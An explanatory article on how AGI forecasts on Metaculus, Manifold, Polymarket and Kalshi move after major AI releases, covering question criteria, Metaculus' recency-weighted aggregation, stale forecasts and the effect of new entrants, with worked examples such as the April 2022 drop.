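# How forecasting platforms and prediction markets react to major AI releases

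## What the platforms ask and what their numbers mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a loose name for AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Researchers have not agreed on a test for it, but several websites publish running forecasts of when it will arrive. The best known are Metaculus, Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi. Journalists and policy analysts often quote these forecasts after a lab releases a major new model, and treat a change in the forecast as a measure of how much the model should change people's expectations. But the four sites forecast different events and produce their numbers in different ways.

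### Platforms and markets

Metaculus is a forecasting platform whose users state probabilities directly. They enter a percentage for a yes-or-no question and spread probability over the possible dates for a question about a date. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives newer forecasts more weight. Once the outcome is known, an administrator resolves the question and every forecaster receives a score.

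Manifold, Polymarket and Kalshi are prediction markets, where traders buy and sell shares in an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. Polymarket and Kalshi use real money, while Manifold uses play money. On the real-money sites, a Yes share pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. People read a price of 15 cents as roughly a 15% chance. A trader who believes the chance is 30% expects to gain by buying at that price, and such purchases push the price up.

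Scores and profits reward accuracy only after the event. No broad AGI question has yet produced a result that forecasters can learn from. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organization RAND, lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. A good record on elections or oil prices is some reason to trust a forecaster on AGI, but a weaker one than a good record on AGI would be.

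### Reading a forecast over dates

A forecaster might give AGI a 25% chance of arriving before 2028, 25% from 2028 to 2031, 25% in the ten years after that, and 25% later or never. The lower quartile is then the start of 2028, the median the start of 2032, and the upper quartile the start of 2042. In this forecast, AGI is as likely as not to arrive before the median. The median need not be the most likely date, and a forecaster with a median of 2032 can still see a serious chance that AGI arrives in 2027.

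Suppose the forecaster responds to a new model by moving ten percentage points from the years after 2041 to the years before 2028. If the forecaster had spread the probability for 2028 to 2031 evenly, the median falls by 1.6 years, to the middle of 2030. For someone with a later median, who had spread 25 points evenly over the twenty years before it, the same shift would move the median by eight years. Modest changes of opinion cause large shifts in medians that are decades away, so a ten-year jump in one period need not reflect a bigger change of mind than a two-year jump in another.

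Real forecast distributions are skewed toward late dates, so a headline that gives only the median leaves out both the spread and the skew. In early 2025, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1,499 forecasters and a median of April 4, 2030. The lower quartile was October 2026, three and a half years before the median, and the upper quartile was April 2038, eight years after it. Forecasters assigned a 1.7% probability to dates beyond 2199.

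Medians also obscure minority forecasts on yes-or-no questions. Around October 2024, Anthony's question on human-machine intelligence parity before 2040 had a median of 97.5% and a mean of 83.2%. Most forecasters were nearly certain, but a minority with far lower forecasts lowered the mean. Members of that minority could have moved from 10% to 60% without changing the median.

### The three Metaculus questions

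Most of the quoted numbers come from three long-running Metaculus questions. For both the weak AGI question (number 3479) and the general AI question (number 5121), forecasters predict when somebody will publicly announce a system that can pass a set of four tests. The parity question (number 384) is a yes-or-no question about a single exam.

| | Weak AGI question | General AI question | Parity question |
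|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | January 2020 | August 2020 | December 2016 |
| Answer | A date | A date | Yes or no, before 2040 |
| Conversation or exam | Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot award | Two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | Two-hour exam alongside three graduate students |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 90% on Winograd schemas (working out what a pronoun refers to); 75th percentile on SAT mathematics | 90% average on a broad academic question set; 90% on a set of programming problems, one attempt each | Questions of the examiners' choosing |
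| Action | Exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* | Assembling a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari | None |
| Human yardstick | Easy for a typical college-educated person | Possible for at least some people | Graduate students in physics, mathematics and computer science |
| Forecasters | 1,700 (October 2025) | 1,800 (March 2026) | 2,800 (November 2025) |
| Community prediction on that date | October 17, 2027 | September 2032 | 96% |

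Both date questions require a single system to pass every test. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), the business-school professor Ethan Mollick counted three of the weak AGI question's four tests as met by February 2026, with only the Atari game outstanding. But his tally, a social media post rather than an official ruling, credits a different system for each test, with GPT-4.5 passing the Turing test, GPT-3 the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 the SAT. AI companies have little commercial reason to attempt the Atari game under the required conditions, and the forecast date may depend partly on whether anyone tries.

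Under the terms reproduced by Our World in Data (2023), the question can be settled by a direct demonstration or by a confident and credible statement from the developers that an existing system could pass. If people dispute the claim, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author decide by majority vote. The resolution date is then the day the system and its abilities first became public, even if the verdict comes much later. A forecaster can therefore sensibly keep some probability on past dates, in case a known system turns out to have qualified.

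The general AI question requires a system to pass four tests, so the slowest one determines the date. Ånestrand (2025), in *Forecasting AGI*, compared the tests with the models available at the time and judged robotics and programming to be the furthest from completion. GPT-4o already scored 88.7% on the academic question set, just short of the required average. A better chatbot is strong evidence about the conversation test but rather indirect evidence about the robotics test, which involves building a model car. A forecaster who follows the resolution criteria closely might therefore move the date very little, even after an impressive release. It is unclear how many forecasters follow the criteria and how many answer the question as its title states it.

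Metaculus has also changed the wording. In February 2025 Ånestrand quoted a requirement of at least 75% on every subject in the academic set, on top of the 90% average. Longterm Wiki's later copies of the page, *Metaculus Question* (February 26, 2026) and *Metaculus AGI Question* (mid-March), include only the average. The change makes the question slightly easier. It probably shifted few forecasts because the required average is so high, but a chart that spans 2025 combines forecasts made under two slightly different wordings. The criteria for the weak AGI question also changed, from defining "an artificial general intelligence" in an older version to only "AI system" in a later one.

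None of the three questions had resolved when last checked. *Will there be Human-machine intelligence parity before 2040?* (Anthony, 2016) was open with a 96% forecast in late November 2025, Mollick still treated the weak AGI question as open in February 2026, and the general AI question was taking forecasts in March. The parity question is the least useful of them for studying releases. Anthony asked forecasters to assume that the exam will take place and gave machines until 2040 to pass it, and the forecasts are so close to 100% that good news about AI can hardly raise them.

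### Contracts on announcements and on Turing tests

The main AGI contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket pay out on what a company announces, and both platforms have mostly avoided tests of ability. Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The CFTC's *Designated Contract Market Products* (2024) lists a Kalshi contract, certified on January 5, 2024, as "Will OpenAI claim to have achieved AGI by date?" Traders see a title without the word "claim". Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, a listing of the contract in a cryptocurrency wallet, states only that OpenAI has to announce that it has attained AGI. Prices there in April 2026 implied a 15% chance of such an announcement before 2027, 26% before 2028 and 44% before 2030.

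A broader Kalshi contract covers any company. Its terms, as given in Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?*, require an explicit statement that the company has achieved AGI, but not proof that the statement is true. Phrases such as "AGI-like" and "near-AGI" don't count. In June 2026 the price for an announcement before 2029 was 64%. Three months earlier, the median on the general AI question was September 2032. These numbers are compatible because a company can claim AGI years before any machine assembles a model Ferrari, as the general AI question requires. A company can also have commercial or legal reasons to use the word or avoid it.

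Polymarket ran a similar contract on whether OpenAI or an official representative would announce by the end of 2025 that the company had created AGI. According to trading records on Struct, the contract had a volume of $358,000 among about 1,000 traders, and No traded at 99.9 cents in late trades. Near the end of 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave such an announcement an 11% to 15% chance in the following year.

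OpenAI came close to declaring AGI when it launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Its president, Greg Brockman, closed the launch with the words "Welcome to the AGI era." Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, pointed out that Brockman was describing a historical period and that OpenAI had not officially declared that it had built AGI. His remark appears to fall short of what the wording of Kalshi's any-company contract requires. Traders still had good reason to react, since a company that talks this way may be closer to making an explicit declaration, regardless of what the model can do.

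Any Manifold user can open a market and write its terms. The site's most prominent AGI market, "AGI When? [High Quality Turing Test]", feeds the countdown clock on its AI page. According to the text quoted in Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, "AGI When?" resolves to the year in which an AI system exists that can pass a high-quality adversarial Turing test, with no requirement for a robot or a company announcement.

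Other Manifold markets have less clearly defined questions. A user called RemNi opened several on whether AGI would come before various other events, then deleted the account, and moderators had to settle on a definition of AGI after traders had already taken positions. In the discussion under RemNi's *Will we get AGI before 2026?*, one moderator weighed an extreme Turing test against a "drop-in remote worker" standard, expected the second to be harder to meet, and disclosed heavy bets on No.

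Some Manifold markets copy the Metaculus criteria, so any differences between their forecasts have causes other than definition. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* mirrors the general AI question and has shown an expected year of 2036, against a Metaculus median of 2032 or 2033. Much of that gap could arise because an expected year is a mean, and a few forecasts far in the future pull a mean later than a median. The market also had only 23 traders. Manifold's *Human-machine intelligence parity achieved before 2030* reuses the parity exam with a deadline ten years earlier, and its 32 traders put the chance at 74%.

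A precisely defined question can still fail to measure what it was meant to measure. In Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, seven traders put a 76% chance on the general AI question resolving because of a system that the market's creator would not call AGI. Seven people betting play money are weak evidence, but the worry is familiar among bettors. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, a column on prediction markets, describes traders who predict events correctly but lose their bets because of the detailed resolution rules.

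### Numbers that do not fit together

Even within Metaculus, forecasts on different questions can conflict. On March 24, 2023, ten days after the release of GPT-4, Chris_Leong (2023), in *Metaculus Predicts Weak AGI in 2 Years and AGI in 10*, noted the median dates for weak AGI and general AI on the forum LessWrong. Around the same time, The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* gave these medians as January 2026 and October 2031, 69 months apart. A commenter on the LessWrong post pointed to another Metaculus question, on the time from weak AGI to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), where the community prediction was 42.6 months. Taken at face value, these forecasts put superintelligence about two years before general AI, which should come first.

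Another commenter attributed this to differences in the criteria. The first replied that the criteria still imply a gap at least as long as the one between the two medians. That does not quite follow, because the difference between two median dates need not equal the median gap. For example, a forecaster might consider three futures equally likely. Weak AGI arrives in 2024, 2026 or 2034, and general AI and superintelligence arrive together in 2027, 2034 or 2036 respectively, so the gaps are three, eight and two years. The forecaster could consistently report median dates of 2026 and 2034, which are eight years apart, and a median gap of three years.

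That would take a rather contrived set of futures, though, and a simpler explanation is that different people answered different questions. The mismatch was still there on October 30, 2025, when *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020) had a median of October 2027 and the general AI question had a median of June 2033, about 68 months later. By that day in 2025, the forecast for the step from weak AGI to superintelligence was 32.8 months. It came from 332 forecasters, while each of the date questions had at least 1,700.

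Much of the spread in AGI forecasts comes from differences in definition. Sarma and colleagues cite a survey of AI researchers whose median date was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. They also found that definitions do not explain all of the spread, because people in the same organization, with similar training and the same data, still reach very different dates.

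A release can change any one of these numbers without changing the others. A new model may pass one test on a list of four, make its developer more willing to use the term "AGI", or attract new participants who read the question differently from the existing ones. A change in the number after a release doesn't by itself show which of these happened.

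## How Metaculus combines forecasts, and what old forecasts do to the result

A Metaculus number can also move after a release because the community prediction gives most of its weight to the most recent forecasts. If a release brings a few dozen users back to a question, they can shift the median by years while more than 1,700 other forecasters leave their forecasts unchanged.

### The calculation

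Metaculus keeps only each user's latest forecast and ranks these forecasts from oldest to newest, starting at 1. Each forecast gets a weight proportional to e^√n, where n is its rank and e is about 2.718. On a yes-or-no question, the community prediction is the weighted median, the value with half of the total weight on either side. Forecasts by bots don't count unless the question page says so.

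Suppose four people forecast 20%, 30%, 60% and 70%, in that order. Their weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4, or 14%, 21%, 28% and 37% of the total. An ordinary median would be 45%, halfway between the two middle forecasts. The weighted median is the third person's 60%, because the first two people have only 34% of the weight and the third brings the total past half.

On a date question, Metaculus weights each user's whole probability distribution and adds the weighted distributions together into one for the community. The community prediction is the median of that combined distribution.

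The weighting dates from at least 2021, when *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* described the community prediction as an average weighted by recency. In autumn 2024 Metaculus reorganized the data feed that outside programmers use, and christian announced in *Updates to Metaculus API* that the community prediction would appear there as "recency_weighted". The announcement listed renamed and removed fields and gave no new formula.

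### How much weight the newest forecasts hold

Adding up e^√n over all ranks gives the total weight. For large N the sum is close to the integral of e^√x from 0 to N. Substituting u = √x turns that integral into 2∫u·e^u du, which gives a total of about

2(√N − 1)e^√N.

The newest k forecasts hold whatever the first N − k do not, so their share is

1 − [(√(N−k) − 1) / (√N − 1)] × e^−(√N − √(N−k)).

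When k is small compared with N, the fraction in brackets is close to 1 and √N − √(N−k) is close to k/(2√N), so the share is roughly 1 − e^(−k/(2√N)). Setting k = √N gives 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%. The newest forecasts hold half of the weight when they number about 1.4 times √N. The table uses the longer formula, which gives slightly higher shares on questions with few forecasts.

| Forecasters (N) | √N, rounded up | Share of weight held by that many newest forecasts | Newest forecasts needed for half the weight |
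|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 43% | 13 (13% of all) |
| 298 | 18 | 43% | 23 (8%) |
| 1,900 | 44 | 41% | 59 (3%) |
| 2,800 | 53 | 40% | 72 (3%) |

Metaculus' documentation gives a rule of thumb that about √N people have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially. The table shows why. Suppose 42 people submit new forecasts on a yes-or-no question with 1,800 forecasters, all lower than everyone else's. They hold 40% of the weight, and the lowest sixth of the older forecasts supplies the other 10% needed to reach the median. The community prediction therefore falls from the 50th percentile of the older forecasts to about the 17th. With equal weights, it would fall only to about the 49th.

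The oldest forecasts get almost no weight. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the oldest 900 forecasts together hold about three millionths of the weight. A standard measure of effective sample size is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. By that measure, the 1,800 forecasters are equivalent to about 160 people with equal votes. News reports that cite the number of forecasters on an AGI question therefore make the combined forecast look better supported than it is.

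### Stale forecasts and active minorities

*Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*, an analysis by a Metaculus employee, points out that a forecast's weight depends on how many others came after it, not its age. A three-year-old forecast keeps its full weight if nobody has forecast since, but a forecast on a busy question can lose most of its weight within weeks. During the influx of April 2022, an AGI question with 298 forecasters received almost 18 forecasts in a week, and its median moved from 2043 to 2039.

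Until enough people return to the question after a release, old forecasts hold the combined forecast near its previous level, even if most of the people who made them have changed their minds. But if the people who return are unrepresentative, a small minority determines the new level.

In a hypothetical date question at the start of 2027, 1,800 forecasters fall into two camps. An early camp of 450 people gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2035, spread evenly over the eight years, and spreads the other 20% evenly over the following twenty years. A late camp of 1,350 people gives it a 20% chance before 2035 and spreads the other 80% evenly over the following forty years. Each camp makes up the same share of old forecasts as of new ones. The community median is then the middle of 2043.

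A lab now releases a major model. In the first scenario, everyone in the late camp adopts the early camp's view in response, but only a few users, a cross-section of the crowd, update their forecasts. If everyone updated, the median would be the start of 2032. In the second scenario, nobody changes their view, but some members of the early camp feel vindicated and return to the site to resubmit the same forecasts. The true median of opinion is still the middle of 2043. The table shows the resulting medians, with decimals as fractions of a year.

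| Forecasts since the release | Their share of the weight | Median if everyone was persuaded | Median if nobody was persuaded | Median if everyone was persuaded, with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 2043.6 | 2043.6 | 2043.6 |
| 10 | 11% | 2040.9 | 2041.1 | 2043.4 |
| 20 | 21% | 2038.4 | 2038.6 | 2043.3 |
| 42 | 40% | 2034.6 | 2034.6 | 2043.1 |
| 100 | 71% | 2033.0 | 2033.1 | 2042.3 |

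After 42 forecasts, the median has moved nine years in both versions. In the first, it must move more than two more years to match what people believe. In the second, the whole move is an artifact, and the median returns to early 2041 if 42 members of the late camp then resubmit their unchanged forecasts.

The example is extreme because it divides the crowd into two sharply different camps and only one returns. Real returning forecasters will be more mixed, but even if the tilt toward one camp were much weaker, the two versions would be hard to tell apart from the median alone. Telling them apart requires following the same people before and after the release, which the available data often do not allow. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and MacKay, 2024), a paper on combining forecasts made at different times, used Metaculus records that did not identify individual forecasters. Those records showed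 how the whole set of forecasts changed, but not how any one person's opinion did.

The last column of the table shows the drawback of dropping recency weighting. With equal weights, the median moves by only half a year when 42 of 1,800 forecasters sincerely change their minds, and a reader would conclude that the release had hardly mattered. Equal weights would have given the right answer in the second version of the story, where nobody was persuaded, but only because they make the median slow to respond to anything.

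Copying makes stale forecasts a bigger problem. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* argued that Metaculus' scoring in 2021 rewarded users for entering the community median on as many questions as possible. A co-author, who was a top-50 forecaster on the site, thought a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months that way. People who copy for points have little reason to come back and update, so their forecasts preserve an old consensus. Those who copy just after a release cause a different problem, because their forecasts rank highest for recency but repeat a number that others produced before the news. Metaculus has since retired the points that the paper discussed, but copying is still possible under its newer scores.

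On a date question, stale forecasts also distort the level of the median. A forecast from 2021 may still put probability on 2023 and 2024, which have passed without AGI. A forecaster who updated would normally move most of that probability to later dates.

### Reaffirmation, withdrawal and expiry

Metaculus has tried several remedies for stale forecasts. *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* announced an early one, a button that resubmits a user's existing forecast with a new date. Users can also sort questions by the age of the last forecast to find those that most need attention. The button lets people who haven't changed their minds keep their influence. It also makes it very easy for the second version of the story above to happen, because a reaffirmed forecast counts as new and goes to the top of the ranking.

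Between mid-2024 and early February 2025, Metaculus added an option to withdraw a forecast, for users who no longer wanted to keep it up to date (Metaculus, 2025). Metaculus (2025) does not list automatic withdrawal among the features added in that period, which suggests that it came later. Under the current rules, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the user updates or reaffirms it. The site emails a reminder first, and users can change the percentage in their settings.

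By default, a forecast expires after 10% of the question's lifetime, which is about five weeks on a one-year question but much longer on the AGI questions. The parity question will have run for 23 years if it stays open until its 2040 deadline, so a forecast on it lasts about 2.3 years. The general AI question opened in August 2020, and its range of dates extends to about the end of 2199. If it is due to stay open for that whole period, a forecast on it lasts 18 years, and none will reach the default limit before 2038. Automatic expiry would then have almost no effect on the AGI number that people quote most, unless many users have chosen a shorter limit.

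Where forecasts expire, the community prediction can move without anyone changing their mind. In an example from Metaculus, which leaves out recency weights, three users forecast 80%, 60% and 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When the user at 60% withdraws, the community prediction falls to 50%, halfway between the other two forecasts. Earlier values on the chart don't change, so the chart shows a drop of ten percentage points on the day of the withdrawal.

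On a large question the direct effect is smaller, because the forecasts that expire are mostly old ones with negligible weight. The indirect effect is larger. Suppose 1,200 of 1,800 forecasts expire. The remaining 600 move down to ranks 1 to 600, where the weights rise more steeply from one rank to the next. Half of the weight is now on the newest 33 forecasts, compared with the newest 57 before. The next 42 people to update after a release would hold 60% of the weight instead of 40%. The combined forecast would therefore jump more after a large round of expiries, even if forecasters respond to news exactly as before.

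Expiry could also move the median months after a release. If people join a question in the same week and don't update their forecasts, those forecasts will all expire in the same week. On a question with a five-year lifetime, that happens six months later. Some people will reaffirm their forecasts when the reminder arrives, which returns them to the top of the ranking, while the rest drop out. The median may therefore move on a date with no news, and a reader of the chart could mistake this for forecasters changing their minds about the model.

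### The accuracy case for recency weighting

Metaculus uses such steep weights despite these problems mainly because they make its forecasts more accurate. The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. The table shows average Brier scores for several ways of combining forecasts on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus.

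| Way of combining forecasts | Equal weights | Recency weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the probabilities | 0.138 | 0.122 |
| Median (the community prediction, when recency-weighted) | 0.134 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of the odds | 0.130 | 0.116 |

Recency weighting lowered the score by 0.013 to 0.016 in every row. Switching from the mean to the geometric mean of the odds, the best of the three methods, lowered it by only 0.006 to 0.008. Recency weighting also improved the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. For the median, that score fell from 0.417 to 0.380 (lower is again better).

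Weighting forecasters by their track record can also help. Metaculus used to publish a second forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which gave more weight to users with good past results and pushed the combined forecast toward 0% or 100%. It scored 0.110 on 722 questions in the same comparison. Its advantage over the community prediction was smaller in other comparisons. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* reported 0.122 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.127 for the community prediction, averaged over the whole time questions were open. Metaculus' own figures for questions resolved in 2021 were 0.107 and 0.108. The company deprecated the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024.

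Large crowds may also forecast well partly because their forecasts are more recent. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* compared the full crowd with small groups of users who had the best reputation scores. Groups of five did worse than all the remaining users combined. Groups of 30 beat the remaining users on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but not on larger ones. The author noted that a big crowd keeps adding new forecasts while a question is open, whereas ten excellent forecasters who meet for one afternoon do not. A commenter suggested that this could explain the entire result if the best forecasters' predictions were older. The analysis did not separate the effect of newer forecasts from the effect of having more forecasters.

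There is much less agreement on how quickly old forecasts should lose weight. *Improving Geopolitical Forecasts with Bayesian Networks* (2026), a study of data from a forecasting tournament, counted the most recent 72% of forecasts when it calculated the crowd's consensus. Hassoun and colleagues cite two other options, which are to keep only the newest 20% or to reduce the weight by a fixed proportion with each later forecast. In their own tests they set that proportion at about a tenth. These rules treat a burst of activity very differently. If 42 of 1,800 forecasts were new, and nothing but recency affected the weights, the new ones would hold:

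- 3% of the weight under the 72% rule
- 12% under the 20% rule
- 40% under Metaculus' formula
- 99% if each forecast weighed a tenth less than the next newer one

The same forecasts that made an AGI median jump by nine years under one of these rules might move it by a few months under another. No event has yet shown which rule suits questions about AGI.

Hassoun and colleagues propose a method that discounts old forecasts only when opinion seems to have changed. For each point in a question's history, they estimate the probability that the forecasts before and after it come from different distributions. A forecast's weight is the probability that the latest such change happened before the forecast was made. On a question about whether Donald Trump would still be president in 2019, they found a probable change in early August 2017. As of October 2017, forecasts made after the change had weights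 between 0.8 and 1, and earlier ones had weights below 0.25. Across 650 Metaculus questions, the method beat the standard alternatives.

This method is attractive for AI releases because a burst of new forecasts would sharply reduce the influence of earlier ones if the two were very different, but leave the weights much as they were if they were similar. However, it could not distinguish between the two versions of the imaginary release. If only the early camp returns, the new forecasts differ from the old ones whether or not anyone has changed their mind, and the method would treat the difference as a change of opinion in both cases.

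The accuracy results also come from questions unlike the AGI ones. The 847 questions in the table had all resolved, and they had a median of 78 forecasters, compared with 1,700 or more for each of the three AGI questions. The scores appear to use the last community prediction before each question closed, when old forecasts are most out of date and recency weighting helps most. New forecasters have less of an advantage on a question that is still years from its answer, because a forecast from last spring may have missed one model release but not the event that decides the question. Even on ordinary questions, the community predictions that moved most tended to be somewhat less accurate. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* found a correlation of 0.26 between the total movement of a question's community prediction and its Brier score, on which higher values mean less accuracy. Hard questions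 probably explain much of this, because they attract both more updating and more errors.

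## Who forecasts after a release

After a release, some of the new forecasts on a question come from people who had already forecast on it, and others come from entrants, who are forecasting on it for the first time. The community prediction can move because existing forecasters change their minds and revise. It can also move without anyone changing their mind, either because entrants hold different views from existing forecasters or because the weighting formula shifts weight toward people who have just returned to the question.

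### Separating revision, weights and entry

Anyone who can see the individual forecasts can separate these effects by recalculating the median one step at a time. For example, suppose A, B, C, D and E have forecast 10%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 25% on a yes-or-no question, in that order. With Metaculus' weights, their median is 25%. After a release, B changes from 20% to 50%, and then F and G join with 60% and 70%. The median doubles to 50%.

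| Step | Median |
|---|---|
| Before the release | 25% |
| B changes to 50% but keeps the low weight of an old forecast | 30% |
| B's forecast moves to the top of the ranking | 40% |
| F and G join | 50% |

Of the 25 points, 5 come from B's change of mind, 10 from the extra weight B's forecast gets for being recent, and 10 from the entrants, F and G. Without the weights, the median of the same five people rises from 25% to 30%, and adding F and G takes it to 40%.

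The split depends on the order of the steps. An analyst who adds F and G before updating B's forecast would attribute 15 points to the entrants, 10 to B's revision and none to the weights. Starting with the people who forecast both before and after the release still makes sense, because that comparison shows whether existing forecasters changed their minds, regardless of what the entrants did. People who withdraw or whose forecasts expire need the same treatment as entrants, in reverse.

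This problem also occurs in the Survey of Professional Forecasters, a quarterly poll about the US economy whose members come and go. Engelberg, Manski and Williams warned in *Assessing the temporal variation of macroeconomic forecasts* that changes in the survey's averages over time reflect both changes in members' expectations and changes in membership. They recommended following individual forecasters instead.

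*Do Survey Joiners and Leavers Differ from Regular Participants?* (Clements, 2021) describes a method Engelberg and colleagues proposed for handling people who answer only before or only after an event. The analyst assumes that their unseen changes were no more extreme than those of people who answered both times, and calculates the range of possible average changes. For example, 100 people forecast an AGI date before and after a release, and their forecasts move one year earlier on average, with individual changes ranging from four years earlier to one year later. If another 50 people join after the release, the average change for all 150 lies between four months and two years earlier. Clements pointed out that the assumption could fail if people who answered only once differ systematically from the rest, which is a real possibility when the release prompted them to join.

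Outsiders can see only the combined forecast and the number of forecasters on the chart on a Metaculus question page, so they usually have to base their arguments on those two numbers.

### April 2022

The best-documented argument of this kind predates ChatGPT. On April 12, 2022, Leong (2022) reported in the Effective Altruism Forum post *6 Year Decrease of Metaculus AGI Prediction* that the weak AGI median had dropped six years, to 2036. Leong attributed the drop to recent research papers and took it as a reason to speed up work on AI alignment. Six days later, Scott Alexander reported in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 4/18/22* (2022) that the median was 2033, and called the drop the sharpest correction in the question's two-year history.

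Alexander listed three pieces of AI news that came out around the time forecasters cut the expected wait for weak AGI from about 20 years to about 10. OpenAI had presented DALL-E 2, an image generator, and Google had presented PaLM, a large language model. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper suggested that labs could train better models with the same computing power. Alexander doubted that this news was enough to explain such a large change. None of the three seemed to him a bigger advance than the original DALL-E or GPT-3, and the past decade had contained four or five results as exciting.

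The other explanation Alexander considered was panic. Many of the AI forecasters on Metaculus read LessWrong, where Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on AI risk, had published a despairing post early that month. Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive fairly soon and probably kill everyone. The post had almost no new argument about when AI would arrive, but its tone strongly affected readers. Alexander, who admitted he was rather panicky too, worried about an information cascade, in which people adopt one another's conclusions without adding evidence. A debate on LessWrong between Yudkowsky and the researcher Paul Christiano had already moved a related Metaculus question by a few percent.

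AllAmericanBreakfast, a commenter under Leong's post, noticed that about 60 people had joined the question within a few days, an increase of about 20%, and suspected that hype about the papers and alarm on LessWrong had attracted them. The commenter could not tell whether they had thought carefully or followed the crowd. Another commenter, Basil Halperin, asked whether earlier forecasters had moved to shorter timelines or new people with shorter timelines had arrived. Halperin wrote that the two would be equally informative in a real-money market, but that on a forecasting platform the arrival of new people could be "just" a composition bias. Halperin had only the forecaster counts, which had risen from 284 to 354 in a month.

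The weighting formula implies that the entrants could have caused the whole drop. If 60 entrants join 300 silent forecasters, they are 17% of the people but hold about 83% of the weight. In a hypothetical case, the existing forecasters spread half of their probability evenly over the 20 years from the start of 2022 and put the rest later, so their median is the start of 2042. The entrants spread half of theirs evenly over the first 12 years and the other half evenly over the next 24, so their median is the start of 2034. The combined median is then August 2035, more than six years earlier than before, even though no forecaster has changed their prediction. With equal weights, it would have moved by only about a year, to November 2040.

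Existing forecasters alone could also have caused the drop. In the same example, they would need to move 15 percentage points of probability from later years to before 2036. That seems a large but not absurd reaction to three strong results in quick succession. It would also make the drop somewhat less puzzling than Alexander found it, since medians that far away move easily.

The 83% figure is an upper limit because it assumes that no existing forecasters returned. If 60 of the 300 had returned during the same days, alternating with the entrants, each group would have held about 49%. The median may also have started to fall before most of the entrants arrived. The AGI question whose median fell from 2043 to 2039 in a week had 298 forecasters at that point. If this was the weak AGI question, as seems likely from the numbers, most of the 70 people who joined that month did so after the median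 had already fallen by four years. Entrants may still have contributed to that early fall, because 14 had already joined and the newest forecasts get so much weight.

Two other comments under Leong's post complicate both explanations. Greg Colbourn pointed out that the median had risen from 2032 in August 2020 to 2047 by October 2021, so the drop mostly reversed an earlier rise. He wondered whether forecasters had grown cautious because OpenAI had not announced GPT-4, and then treated PaLM as its equivalent. Ryan Carey thought AI had already nearly solved the question's four tests, and that passing them would fall far short of automating all human work. If Carey was right, someone who first read the criteria in April 2022 might have chosen an earlier date than the standing forecasts even without hearing of PaLM. The news would then have mattered because it brought new readers to the question.

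### A growing crowd

The number of forecasters on the weak AGI question kept rising, from over 600 at the start of 2023 to over 1,500 at the end of 2024, according to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025), a study mainly of bond yields around releases. Roughly 60% of the forecasters at the end of 2024 had therefore joined in the previous two years. Growth then slowed, and a Metaculus listing from mid-2026 showed about 1,800 forecasters.

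An increase of about 900 forecasters in two years averages 37 entrants a month. On a question with 1,000 forecasters, the newest 37 hold 46% of the weight if nobody else updates, so entrants could move the median noticeably even in a month without a release. Comparing releases with randomly chosen placebo dates accounts for this steady inflow, but not for a rush of entrants caused by the release itself.

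The same number of new entrants holds less of the weight in a larger crowd. Sixty entrants would hold 83% of the weight alongside 300 silent forecasters and 51% alongside 1,800. That 51% is still enough to decide the median, but 60 people are a much smaller fraction of 1,800, so the rush is now easier to overlook in the forecaster count, which Metaculus' listings round to the nearest hundred or so.

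### Panels with the same members

If the same people forecast twice and their forecasts are weighted equally, a change in the combined forecast cannot come from new forecasters joining or from a change in weighting. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) came close to meeting these conditions in January 2023, when eight of its members estimated the probability of an AI that could pass an adversarial Turing test against someone in the top 5% for general knowledge who had access to experts. On average, they gave 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 and 81% by 2100. Their individual medians ranged from 2034 to 2060.

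A few months earlier, the group had given AGI a 32% chance of arriving by late 2042 and a 73% chance by 2100. Samotsvety described those figures as "a bit lower" than the new ones, but a straight line between the January figures for 2030 and 2050 gives about 50% by late 2042, nearly 20 points higher than before.

Nearly the same people took part both times. In a group of eight, replacing the member with the lowest probability for 2050 (44%) with someone at the highest (75%) would raise the average by only four points. One such replacement could not explain most of the rise, so members probably revised their forecasts.

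Samotsvety gave several reasons for the change. Its members had spent more time on the topic and on the newest AI systems, and had watched other people build applications on them. They had also come to rely less on skeptical base rates and more on thinking through progress year by year. Only part of the change was therefore a response to new models. The group also warned that members interested in AI may have been more likely to take part. A fixed panel can be unrepresentative from the start, and its members can influence one another when they discuss their forecasts.

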